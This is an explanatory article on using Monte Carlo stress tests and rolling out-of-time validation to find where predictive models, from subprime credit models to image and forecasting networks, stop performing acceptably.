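# Monte Carlo stress tests and rolling validation for finding where AI models become unstable

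## What is tested, and what an instability boundary is

Testers use Monte Carlo stress testing and rolling validation to find out, before an AI model goes into use, under what conditions it stops working well. In Monte Carlo stress testing, they randomly change the model's inputs many times and record how often it fails. In rolling validation, they train the model on data up to some date, score it on later data, then move the date forward and repeat. Both methods apply to any model built from data and used to make predictions or decisions, from a short formula for loan defaults to a large language model. Testers use both to locate an instability boundary, which is the level of noise, the amount of missing data, the year or the type of customer at which performance is no longer good enough.

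### A credit model that passed its test

The American subprime mortgage market is a well-documented example of the problem. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) built a default model similar in approach to one that the rating agency S&P used. The model used facts that a lender can put on paper, chiefly the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate and the type of mortgage, to estimate the probability that the borrower would default within two years.

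They first checked the approach on quiet years. For borrowers who supplied little documentation, they fitted a model to loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults among the 1999 loans, then added the 1999 loans to the data and predicted defaults for 2000. The average error did not differ significantly from zero in either year. For fully documented loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 percentage points in 2000, which was statistically significant but small.

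The researchers then fitted a model to all the loans of 1997 to 2000 and applied it, unchanged, to the loans of the next six years. It predicted too few defaults for every year, and the gap grew. Of the 2004 loans, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 points more than the model had predicted. The shortfall was 14.7 points for 2005 and 25.5 for 2006. When they refitted the model each year on all the loans up to the year before, the errors shrank, but the 2006 shortfall was still 15.1 points.

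Rajan and colleagues trace much of this to securitization, the practice of selling loans to investors. Investors can see a borrower's credit score but not what a loan officer learns in an interview, such as that the applicant may soon lose a job. A lender who plans to sell the loan therefore has little reason to find this out, so borrowers with the same score became worse risks as securitization spread. As Rajan put it in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* (2009), "When incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes." Falling house prices also contributed, though about half of the error remained after the researchers accounted for house prices and refitted the model on newer loans.

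The average error of 1999 and 2000 could hardly have revealed the danger, because it described loans from a period when lenders still screened their borrowers and the condition that later mattered had barely varied. Breaking the average down by type of borrower would not have helped either. Among the low-documentation loans of those years, the errors had no significant relation to credit score or loan size. The researchers found the largest errors among borrowers with low scores and large loans only from 2001, after conditions had changed.

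In an average, many small errors can also outweigh a few very large ones. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, scored one forecasting model on 1,428 monthly data series and found a long tail of series with errors far above the usual level. A breakdown does help here, and they trained a second model to predict which series would fall in the tail.

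### Data, shift and stress

Developers build a model from a training set. To check that the model has learned something more general than those examples, they score it on data they kept back, called the held-out test set. They usually pick the held-out cases at random from the same pool, so the test set comes from the same years, lenders and habits as the training set. Rajan and colleagues set a harder test by using out-of-time data, which in their case meant loans from a later period than any in the training set. The low-documentation models still passed, because 1999 and 2000 resembled the years before them.

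A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model is later applied to. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, distinguish two forms. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a recession brings in more applicants with low incomes. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, though the inputs may look the same. The subprime failure was largely concept drift. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe a change in "the mapping from observables to loan defaults". Concept drift limits what testers can learn by perturbing old data, because changing the inputs leaves the recorded outcomes the same. If testers had added noise to the credit scores of 1999 borrowers, each record would still have contained the outcome of a carefully screened loan.

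A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's input, such as added noise, a missing value or a reworded question, and its severity is a number that expresses how strong the change is. Under random stress, testers draw perturbations from a perturbation distribution, which sets how likely each one is, without considering where the model is weak. For example, they might raise or lower every loan applicant's stated income by a random few percent and repeat this a thousand times. Under adversarial stress, testers search for perturbations that make the model fail. A dishonest loan broker does the same when they find that an extra $400 of stated income turns a refusal into an approval.

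*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) distinguishes accidents, in which nature sets the timing and size of the shock, from intentional attacks, in which the attacker chooses both. The subprime lenders' case fits neither description neatly. Nobody was searching for the inputs on which the default model did worst, but lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported figures and to ignore unreported facts. The model's errors were concentrated where those facts mattered most.

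### Four meanings of instability

"Unstable" can mean any of four things, and a model can be unstable in one sense but stable in the others. Bank validators, whose methods Sudjianto and Zhang describe, have tests for all four.

In the most familiar kind of instability, the model's average score under some condition falls below the tolerance, which is the lowest performance (or highest failure rate) its user will accept. Validators look for such a fall by scoring the model separately on successive periods of time. How the tolerance is set matters. Inácio and colleagues allow their threshold between ordinary and large errors to be set either by expert judgment or at a percentile of the errors themselves. A percentile is convenient, but if the worst tenth of cases count as failures, a tenth of cases will fail however good the model is.

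Performance can also vary widely between trials. If the tolerance is 90% accuracy, and half of all trials score 99% and the other half 85%, the average of 92% passes even though half the trials fail. Validators check for this spread by changing the random seed, which determines how the software divides the data into training and test sets, and comparing the scores.

Validators also test for flips, in which a slight change to one input reverses the model's answer. A small change in an applicant's credit score or income should not produce a very different loan decision, so validators add a little noise to the inputs and check whether each decision changes. Flips may not affect average accuracy at all. If noise turns 50 correct decisions in a thousand into wrong ones and 50 wrong decisions into correct ones, accuracy stays the same even though 100 applicants receive a different answer.

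Finally, the fitted model itself may change when its developers retrain it. Validators rebuild it on a fresh sample of the data, or from different starting values, and check whether the result is much the same. Two versions of a yes-or-no model can each be right in 90% of cases and still disagree on up to 20% of all cases, if they make mistakes on different people. This matters to banks because, as Sudjianto and Zhang note, American lenders must give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal, and reasons that change with every retraining would be awkward to defend.

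### The boundary

An instability boundary is the set of conditions *c* at which a model's performance *P*(*c*) equals the tolerance *t*. It separates the conditions under which the model is good enough for its user from those under which it is not. Where performance jumps past the tolerance without equalling it, the boundary lies at the jump.

In an invented example, a loan model is tested under one condition, random noise in the applicant's stated income. Severity is the typical size of the noise as a percentage of income. The model decides 94% of cases correctly without noise, 93% at a severity of 5%, 91% at 10%, 88% at 15% and 84% at 20%. With a tolerance of 90%, the boundary lies between severities of 10% and 15%, and linear interpolation puts it at about 11.7%. With a stricter tolerance of 92%, the same model's boundary is at 7.5%. A boundary therefore means little unless it is reported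 with the tolerance, the performance measure and the perturbation distribution.

When only one condition varies, the boundary is normally a point, or several points if performance dips and recovers. With a second condition, such as the share of missing fields on the application form, the boundary becomes a curve, because a model that tolerates 11% noise on complete forms may tolerate only 6% when a fifth of the fields are empty. Performance can also be measured by something other than average accuracy. For example, a bank concerned about reversed decisions can draw the boundary where 2% of decisions are reversed.

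Time can also serve as the condition. If a user of the subprime model had been willing to accept a shortfall of up to 10 points in predicted defaults, the version left fixed after 2000 would have exceeded that limit between the 2004 and 2005 loans. The refitted version, with shortfalls of 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 for 2006, would have exceeded it a year later. But a date is only a proxy for what changed in the world, here mainly lending practice and house prices, so the date alone cannot be used to predict when the model will next exceed the limit.

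### Where the practice comes from

The random sampling comes from physics. At Los Alamos in the late 1940s, Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and their colleagues used random numbers to estimate how neutrons spread through fissile material, because the problem was too hard to solve exactly. They named the method after the casino at Monte Carlo.

The practice of asking in advance what would break a model comes more from banking. In a supervisory stress test, a bank estimates how a severe but plausible recession would affect its loans and whether the bank would survive. Nagaraj and Lee describe a variant, reverse stress testing, that starts with the failure and works back to its causes. The aim is to find "what scenario breaks us", and an instability boundary gives similar information about a model. But a stress test is only as good as the models it uses. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) studied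 the one earlier American attempt to tie capital requirements to a stress test, for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and called it a "spectacular failure". They found that one reason was the regulator's failure to update its model of mortgage performance as the market changed.

Banks also validate their models one at a time. For fifteen years, the main American guidance on how to do so was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC also withdrew its own copy of the 2011 guidance and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Earlier descriptions of bank practice, including Sudjianto and Zhang's, refer to the old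 letter.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists out-of-sample and out-of-time testing among the ways to test a model. The agencies expect validation to inform "judgments about acceptable performance ranges", and they suggest that a bank consider adjusting or rebuilding a model whose errors stay outside the bank's thresholds, which are effectively tolerances. They don't mention random perturbations or a search for the worst input. They say the guidance is not enforceable and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and too quick to change.

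For those systems, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework on November 4. Since a recent executive order, the agency has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework places no new expectations on banks. However, it suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

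None of this guidance settles what a sound test is, and people who test models hold three views. Some think testers should draw perturbations at random from a stated distribution and count the failures, because the count estimates how often the model will fail under those conditions. Others think testers should score the model on real data from a later period, because the world changes in ways that nobody thinks to simulate. A third group thinks testers should search for the worst input the model could meet, because an opponent will search for it too.

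## The case for random stress

Most bad inputs to a model are accidents. A sensor wears out, a connection drops, or a clerk types an extra zero. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes such faults as routine in industrial data. Nobody picks them for their effect on the model, so random draws can imitate them, and this makes the failure count informative. The argument fits a wind turbine better than a loan application, where the applicant supplies the data and has something to gain from the answer.

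Supporters of random stress also accept that some failures will happen. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a neural network that classifies objects in a self-driving car's path. Nobody is likely to train one that withstands every small disturbance, so to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, the manufacturer needs to know whether the chance of failure is below an acceptable level. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, notes that engineers already rate the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant by its probability of failure per demand. A model's failure rate could be combined with figures for its backup systems in the same kind of calculation, though Zhao says that nobody has yet worked out a rigorous way to do this.

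The alternative is to ask whether any allowed perturbation makes the model fail. Suppose one loan model reverses its decision on one in ten million small changes to an application, and another on one in twenty. Both models can fail, but a bank would use the first and reject the second. Proving that a model has no failing input can also take a lot of computation. When Webb and colleagues wrote, such proofs did not scale to ordinary image classifiers.

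### Equal scores, different models

A held-out test isn't enough to show how a model will respond to stress, because models with the same score can respond very differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

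D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, summarize experiments in which a team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with the same code and data. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting values and the order in which they saw the images. All fifty performed practically alike on the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies blur, pixelation and other corruptions to the same photographs. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than it had on the clean images, and a copy's result on one corruption poorly predicted its result on another. The pattern also appeared in a larger model, pre-trained on 300 million images, when the team varied only the seed of the final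 training stage.

The same thing happened in medicine. Models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a new type of camera than their ordinary test scores suggested. Models that classified skin conditions were stable overall but varied within individual skin types. Small changes in training a model to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records altered how much it relied on the patient's physiology versus signs of hospital routine.

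A bank validator who retrains a model from different starting values is looking for this kind of variation, but comparing held-out scores will not reveal it, so some form of stress test is necessary. The experiments don't show that the stress has to be random, though. The camera and skin-type tests used real photographs from other conditions, so they also support the case for testing on real data instead.

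### The failure probability

To quantify random stress, a tester needs a failure condition and a perturbation distribution *p*(*x*) over perturbed inputs *x*. For a loan applicant's income, the distribution might be a bell curve centered on the stated figure with a standard deviation of 5%. For a photograph, each pixel might shift by a random amount, with all amounts up to some limit equally likely.

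Webb and colleagues express the failure condition as a function *s*(*x*), calculated from the model's output, that is zero or more exactly when the model fails. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose predicted chance of default is 8% or higher, and the model puts one applicant at 6%. Then *s*(*x*) can be the prediction for the perturbed application, in percent, minus 8. It starts at −2 and reaches zero when the noise turns the approval into a refusal. For an image classifier, *s*(*x*) is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the class the model chose for the original image.

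The failure probability *q* is the total probability of all the inputs on which the model fails:

*q* = Pr(*s*(*X*) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[*s*(*x*) ≥ 0] *p*(*x*) d*x*

The term 1[*s*(*x*) ≥ 0] equals 1 where the model fails and 0 elsewhere. If the model's original answer was right, 1 − *q* is its probabilistic robustness for that input. This condition is needed because Zhao's definition counts the perturbations that leave the answer unchanged, even if the answer is wrong. A model that is wrong about an applicant and stays wrong under all noise therefore scores 100%. To describe the model as a whole, testers average over many inputs from the population it will serve.

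### How many trials

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a model of realistic size, so testers estimate it. They draw *n* perturbed inputs, run the model on each, count the failures *k*, and take *k*/*n* as the Monte Carlo estimate of *q*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). With 30 failures in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 3% and the standard error about 0.54 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.9% and 4.1%. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. The formula does not depend on the number of input fields, so an image with thousands of pixels needs no more trials than a form with ten boxes.

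If no trial fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

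This is a special case of the exact binomial test, which Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, recommend over approximate methods that can mislead when the sample is small or the rate is close to zero. To test a given rate after *k* failures, the tester adds the binomial probabilities of 0 through *k* failures at that rate and rules the rate out if the sum is below 5%. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

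Measuring a small failure rate takes far more trials than bounding it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, point out that the error has to be judged relative to the rate, since an error of 0.1 percentage points is small for a rate of 3% but ten times as large as a rate of 0.01%. For a failure rate *q* estimated from *n* trials, the relative error is √((1 − *q*)/*q*) divided by √*n*. When the rate is 1 in 10,000, the numerator is about 100, so a relative error of 10% takes about a million trials, of which about a hundred will be failures.

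| Failure rate | Clean trials that show the rate is lower (95% confidence) | Trials that measure it to within 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100 million |

These figures assume independent trials. If a tester perturbs one applicant's form 3,000 times, the bound holds only for that applicant. Thirty perturbations for each of a hundred applicants also make 3,000 trials, but if the failures cluster on a few applicants, those trials provide little more information than a hundred independent ones.

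A tester who cannot run millions of trials can use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that produces failures more often and corrects for the difference. If a failing input is fifty times as likely under the new distribution as under the real one, the tester counts it as a fiftieth of a failure. The method works well if the new distribution covers every region where the model fails. Bai and colleagues explain that if there are two separate regions and the tester samples around only one, an occasional draw will land in the other and receive an enormous weight, which ruins the estimate. They avoid this by using the model's internal structure to search for the most likely failing point in each region. Their guarantees cover random forests and common kinds of neural network, with bell-curve noise on the inputs.

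### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which needs no access to the model's internals. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. A loan applicant who starts at −2 has to pass −1.5 and −1 before reaching 0, and it is much easier to estimate the chance of each stage, given the one before, than the chance of getting all the way from −2 to 0. Multiplying the chances of the stages gives the failure probability. The procedure below uses the settings that Webb and colleagues chose for their main test.

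1. Draw 10,000 perturbed inputs from the perturbation distribution and calculate *s* for each.
2. Find the value of *s* that only the top tenth of the inputs reach, and make it the current level. If it is above 0, use 0 instead.
3. Record the share of inputs at or above the level, normally one tenth. If the level is 0, go to step 6.
4. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
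5. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that would take *s* below the level. (If some perturbations are likelier than others, the procedure also refuses some of the steps towards unlikely ones.) The copies spread out over the region above the level. Return to step 2 with these new inputs.
6. Multiply all the recorded shares. The inputs at or above level 0 are examples of failures, which developers can study.

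If the procedure records a share of one tenth ten times and then finds that 40% of the inputs are failures, the estimate is 0.1¹⁰ × 0.4, or 4 in 100 billion. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion trials to measure that rate with a relative error of 10%. Splitting reaches about the same precision with about 100 million model runs, nearly all in step 5, if the moves make the copies fully independent. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, however, a million plain trials take less computation than splitting.

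If a model has no failing inputs, the level would keep rising without ever reaching 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a minimum the tester sets in advance, and report the failure probability as zero.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small neural network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. Other researchers had defined 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and the network was small enough for formal verification, which proves whether a violation exists. The network could violate 172 of the properties. Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on all 500, using 10 billion draws per property for plain sampling. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed 8. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. A typical run took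 about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

By the arithmetic above, 10 billion draws without a violation put the violation rate of each missed property below about 3 in 10 billion. That may be enough for a manufacturer worried about accidents, but it doesn't show that the network could never violate those properties. The failing inputs may have a probability below the minimum, or exactly zero, under the chosen distribution. Webb and colleagues concede that their method may be unsuitable where a capable adversary chooses the inputs.

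Webb and colleagues had no proof to compare with on larger networks, so they checked splitting against plain sampling on image classifiers, the largest of which had about two million parameters. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. The estimates for rarer failures rest on the assumption that the random moves in step 5 spread the copies well. More moves gave better estimates, and images with more pixels needed more moves.

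Another of their experiments shows how a failure rate adds information to a yes-or-no answer. They further trained a handwritten-digit classifier to resist small pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, they repeatedly estimated the probability of failure for changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The network already withstood most changes of 0.1 before the extra training, and it improved at 0.2. At 0.3, it began to get worse after about 20 rounds of training. A developer who tested only changes of up to 0.1, the limit used in training, would have missed this decline.

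### Later estimators

Zhao lists fifteen papers since 2019 that estimate probabilistic robustness or something close to it, starting with one by Webb and colleagues. Some make the sampling faster. One group refined splitting in 2021, and in 2023 used the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to each input, to guide the random moves. Others calculate guaranteed limits on the failure probability. PROVEN, a 2019 method, bounds the network's output between two linear functions and derives a limit from them, which requires access to the network's internal weights. Two papers from 2022 replace pixel noise with changes such as rotating or shifting the image.

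Several papers change the quantity being estimated rather than the method. A failure probability doesn't distinguish narrow misses from disasters, so some researchers use conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the model's loss over the worst few percent of perturbations. Researchers usually choose a tolerance, test each input against it at some confidence level, and report the share of inputs that pass. Mu and Lim object that this makes papers with different tolerances hard to compare. They propose "tower robustness", the probability that the model is right about a random perturbation of a random input. Its definition needs no tolerance, although the limits they calculate for it still use one.

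These estimators have no common benchmark, so nobody can say which is most accurate for a given amount of computing. Twelve of the fifteen papers deal only with image classification. The other three include one on the explanations that accompany a model's answers and one on text-to-image generators, in which researchers perturbed characters in the prompt.

### Tables and time series

Most models in banks and hospitals use tables, which are harder to perturb than images because the columns depend on each other, some accept only whole numbers, and some hold categories with no natural order. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (2024), by Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, sets out rules for such data. The method adds noise that preserves the correlations between columns, so that a customer's bills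 for two successive months tend to rise or fall together. It rounds whole-number columns and keeps values within the range of the original data. An "adaptive" version adds less noise where customers are closely packed and more where they are sparse. For categories, the method treats two values as close if customers with those values have similar average outcomes, and it allows only combinations that occur in the training data.

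They tried this on public data about credit card customers in Taiwan, using three models to predict who would default. The models were a generalized linear model, the traditional kind of credit formula; XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; and a neural network. XGBoost did best on the test data, but it also had the largest gap between training and test performance, a common sign that a model has learned the noise in its training data. To see whether that made it unstable, they perturbed each test customer's data 100 times and measured the typical change in the prediction.

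The stability ranking depended on what Prakash and colleagues perturbed. When they added noise of 5% of a standard deviation to the numeric columns alone, the linear model was the most stable, with an average change of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the neural network and 0.52 for XGBoost. When they perturbed only the categories (sex, education and marital status), XGBoost was the most stable and the neural network the least, because the network relied more on those columns. The neural network was also the least stable when they perturbed everything together. Adaptive noise cut all three scores for the numeric columns to less than a third of their earlier values without changing their order. Prakash and colleagues preferred XGBoost because it still predicted best on the perturbed data and was not much less stable than the linear model.

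They recommend their measure for comparing models rather than for passing or failing a single one. It has no natural threshold and is not a failure probability, but a bank could turn the same trials into one by defining *s*(*x*) as the distance past its refusal threshold. A large change in a prediction is not always a fault. If the risk of default really jumps after a missed payment, a good model's prediction should jump too.

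In *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025) use random perturbations to choose between models. Hospitals often have data on few patients, and several models may score about the same on a small validation set, the data developers set aside for choosing between candidates. Zhang and colleagues make many noisy copies of the validation set, leaving the diagnoses unchanged, and score each model on every copy. They then pick the model with the best low-end score, such as the 25th percentile, which favors a steadier model over one with a few poor results.

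They compared the perturbation method with choosing the model that scored best on the original validation set, and used separate data to check which choice was better. In one test they assumed that a clinic could treat only a tenth of its patients, and scored each model by how many of the true cases the clinic would reach by using it. On cervical cancer data, the perturbation method picked the better model 60% of the time and the ordinary method 27%, with ties in the rest. On breast cancer data, the figures were 52% and 20%. When the clinic could treat at least half of the breast cancer patients, the two methods did equally well.

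These are best-case results, because Zhang and colleagues report them for the noise level that gave their method its largest advantage. That level was 0.01 for the cervical cancer test and 0.2 to 0.3 for breast cancer, and they found no level that suited all data. For another performance measure on the cervical data, the best level was one millionth. Noise that small barely stresses a model, so the gain is hard to attribute to robustness. A hospital would have to set the level before knowing which model was better, ideally from what it knows about the errors of its instruments.

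For time series, Windmann and colleagues built SensorFault-Bench, which tests forecasting models on Beijing air quality, wind turbine output, electricity transformer readings, and freeway traffic around San Francisco. Each model receives 96 hours of past readings and predicts the next 6 or 96 hours. The benchmark damages the past readings in one of eight ways and leaves the future values unchanged. A sensor may drift, lose amplitude, become noisy, produce a spike or get stuck on one value. Readings may also go missing, or a stretch of them may run too fast or too slow. For each trial, the software draws a severity between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At a severity of 1, the missing-data fault removes half of the readings, and the noise fault adds noise as large as the sensor's normal variation.

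For each of eight types of fault, the benchmark divides the model's average squared error on damaged data by its error on clean data. The model's final score is the worst of the eight, so good results on seven types of fault cannot offset a bad result on the eighth. However, the score for each type averages over severity, so it can miss a sudden collapse at high severity when the model does well in the milder trials.

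The most accurate model on clean data was often not the best one under faults. On the traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error but the second-largest deterioration, and ModernTCN made smaller errors once the sensors failed. On the wind turbine data, ModernTCN was slightly better than a simpler network on clean readings but worse under faults. Chronos-2, a large pre-trained model that forecasts without further training, deteriorated most on the transformer and traffic data. On the other two datasets, it held up well under faults, but its clean-data forecasts were no better than repeating the last reading. Noise did the most damage to the air and turbine forecasts, while stuck sensors and missing readings did more damage to the transformer and traffic forecasts.

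### The assumed distribution and the test code

All these results depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. Running more trials reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct a wrong distribution. Suppose a forecasting model fails on 0.1% of inputs with ordinary noise and on 20% of inputs with a gap in the readings. If one input in a thousand has a gap, the overall failure rate is 0.12%. If one in twenty has a gap, it is 1.1%. This nine-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often sensors drop out.

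Supporters of random stress can reply that the assumption is at least explicit. If the tester reports the two rates separately, each user can combine them with the frequency of gaps in their own plant and get the right total. The tester can also repeat the trials under several distributions and see whether the decision changes, as Prakash and colleagues did with raw and adaptive noise. Windmann and colleagues made the severity settings adjustable so that users can match them to a particular system's recorded faults. They chose their own settings to make datasets comparable, not to match fault rates in the field, and they say the scores therefore cannot certify a system as safe or set its operating limits.

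This reply works for conditions that the tester has thought of. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found one that testers had overlooked. They trained an image classifier, InceptionV3, on pictures with added noise and tested it on the most severe noise in ImageNet-C. It classified 57% of the pictures correctly when they added the noise in memory and passed the pictures straight to the model, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's published image files, which had the same type and strength of noise. The benchmark's makers had saved the noisy pictures as JPEG files, and the compression left traces that a person can hardly see. The model was 99% confident that one noisy picture showed a space shuttle, but after compression it classified the picture as a submarine.

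The choice of files also affected the comparison between models. Training on noisy pictures raised average accuracy across all five strengths of this noise from 40% to 68% when the software added the noise in memory, but only from 37% to 40% on the compressed files. A tester could therefore conclude that the training had largely worked or that it had achieved very little, depending on which version of the pictures they used.

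In effect, the perturbation distribution includes everything done to an input before it reaches the model, including steps that testers regard as mere file handling. Testers can reduce the risk by sending perturbed inputs through the same software that the finished product will use, and by publishing the exact files so that others can repeat the test. But they can only include steps they know about. Ten billion draws of noise added in memory would have measured the 57% very precisely but missed the drop to 10%, because none of them would have included the compression that caused it.

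## The case for later data

Image compression disrupted the tests by Ford and colleagues, and nobody had thought to simulate it. Advocates of testing on later data argue that testers will always overlook some such change, and that real records make up for this. If a hospital replaces its scanners or a bank starts lending in another state, the next year's data include the change at its real frequency, along with everything else that changed at the time. For models with opponents, such as malware detectors, later data also include what those opponents tried.

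Later records also come with their own outcomes, so unlike perturbed old data, they can reveal concept drift, such as the decline in screening before the subprime crisis. This is the best argument for using later data.

### Simulated and natural changes

Experiments also provide evidence that simulated changes are a poor guide to the changes that occur. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. In the synthetic tests, a program altered existing images with noise, blur or changes designed to fool a classifier. The natural tests used new, unaltered photographs. One of these was ImageNetV2, a set of pictures that other researchers gathered by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets, but ordinary classifiers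 do worse on the new one.

A classifier that is better in general tends to do better on every test, so a high score on altered images does not by itself indicate robustness. Taori and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective robustness:

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one. The function *β*, fitted to 78 models trained without special measures, gives the accuracy expected on the changed test from an ordinary model with the same standard score. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the changed one, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

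Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation for robustness to attacks was −0.05. No single corruption consistently predicted robustness across the natural tests. Brightness and blur came closer than most, but training models on brightened or blurred pictures did not make them robust to new datasets. Training on much more varied data helped, but not reliably. The best such model cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than its standard score predicted.

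Some synthetic training did help, however. A method that distorts training images in many ways gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Models trained to resist attacks also scored an average of 6.7 points higher than expected on one set that tests small differences between neighboring video frames. But the training had lowered their accuracy so much that comparable models without it still got more of the difficult frames right.

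Later studies mostly support the distinction. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions, had the best effective robustness on all seven natural tests but were no more robust than standard models to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Results also differ between natural tests. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) compared 78 models trained only on ImageNet with 55 that were first trained on other data. The second group was much more robust on sketches of objects but hardly more robust on ImageNetV2. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model that is robust to one real change will be robust to another.

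Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) view simulation more favorably in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They studied models that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared scores on artificially corrupted pictures with scores on real photographs taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness. The overall correlation was 0.76, and they concluded that synthetic corruptions can replace the collection of real ones for ranking models. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and only 0.27 between artificial changes in brightness and performance at night. Artificial frost predicted real fog (0.68) much better than artificial fog did. These correlations are between raw scores, so part of the agreement must come from better models doing better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed.

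None of these image datasets is strictly a test over time. ImageNetV2 is newer than ImageNet, but it was built to reproduce the original, not to record what had changed since. The image studies show that real changes differ from simulated ones, but testers need dated records to find out how change over time affects a model.

### The rolling procedure

Suppose that in January 2026 a bank wants to use rolling validation to test a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within twelve months. The bank has loan data going back to 2014.

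1. Choose the cut-off dates before looking at any scores, for example the first day of every quarter from January 2020 to October 2024. The first date must leave enough earlier data to train on.
2. Choose a training window. An expanding window contains everything from 2014 up to the cut-off. A sliding window contains only the most recent stretch, say four years, and drops the oldest quarter each time a new one comes in.
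3. Leave a gap for late outcomes. On January 1, 2020, the bank knew the full twelve-month result only for loans made by the start of 2019, so the loans of 2019 stay out of the training set.
4. Train the model on the permitted data, including any choice of settings, and score it on the loans made in the quarter after the cut-off.
5. Record the score, move to the next cut-off and repeat.

The bank now has twenty scores in date order. It can average them, but it should also look at how much they vary. *An aggregated metrics framework for multicriteria model validation using rolling origin evaluation* proposes several summary measures, including one that combines the average and standard deviation of a model's error across the splits. In a case study on forecasts of economic growth under normal, bad and good conditions, the choice of model could depend on the measure used. The bank therefore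 needs to decide in advance whether average performance or consistency matters more.

The choice of window depends on how quickly old data lose their value. An expanding window may be the only one long enough to include the last recession, but old cases can mislead. Some models for tables make a prediction by looking up similar past cases. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that on TabReD, a collection of industrial tables in which the test cases come later than the training cases, the look-up finds past cases that closely resemble the new one but whose outcomes no longer apply. Looking up a more varied set of cases raised TabPFN-v2's accuracy from 84.4% to 85.0%. It lowered TabICL's from 86.0% to 85.6%, because TabICL already drew on a large random sample of the past.

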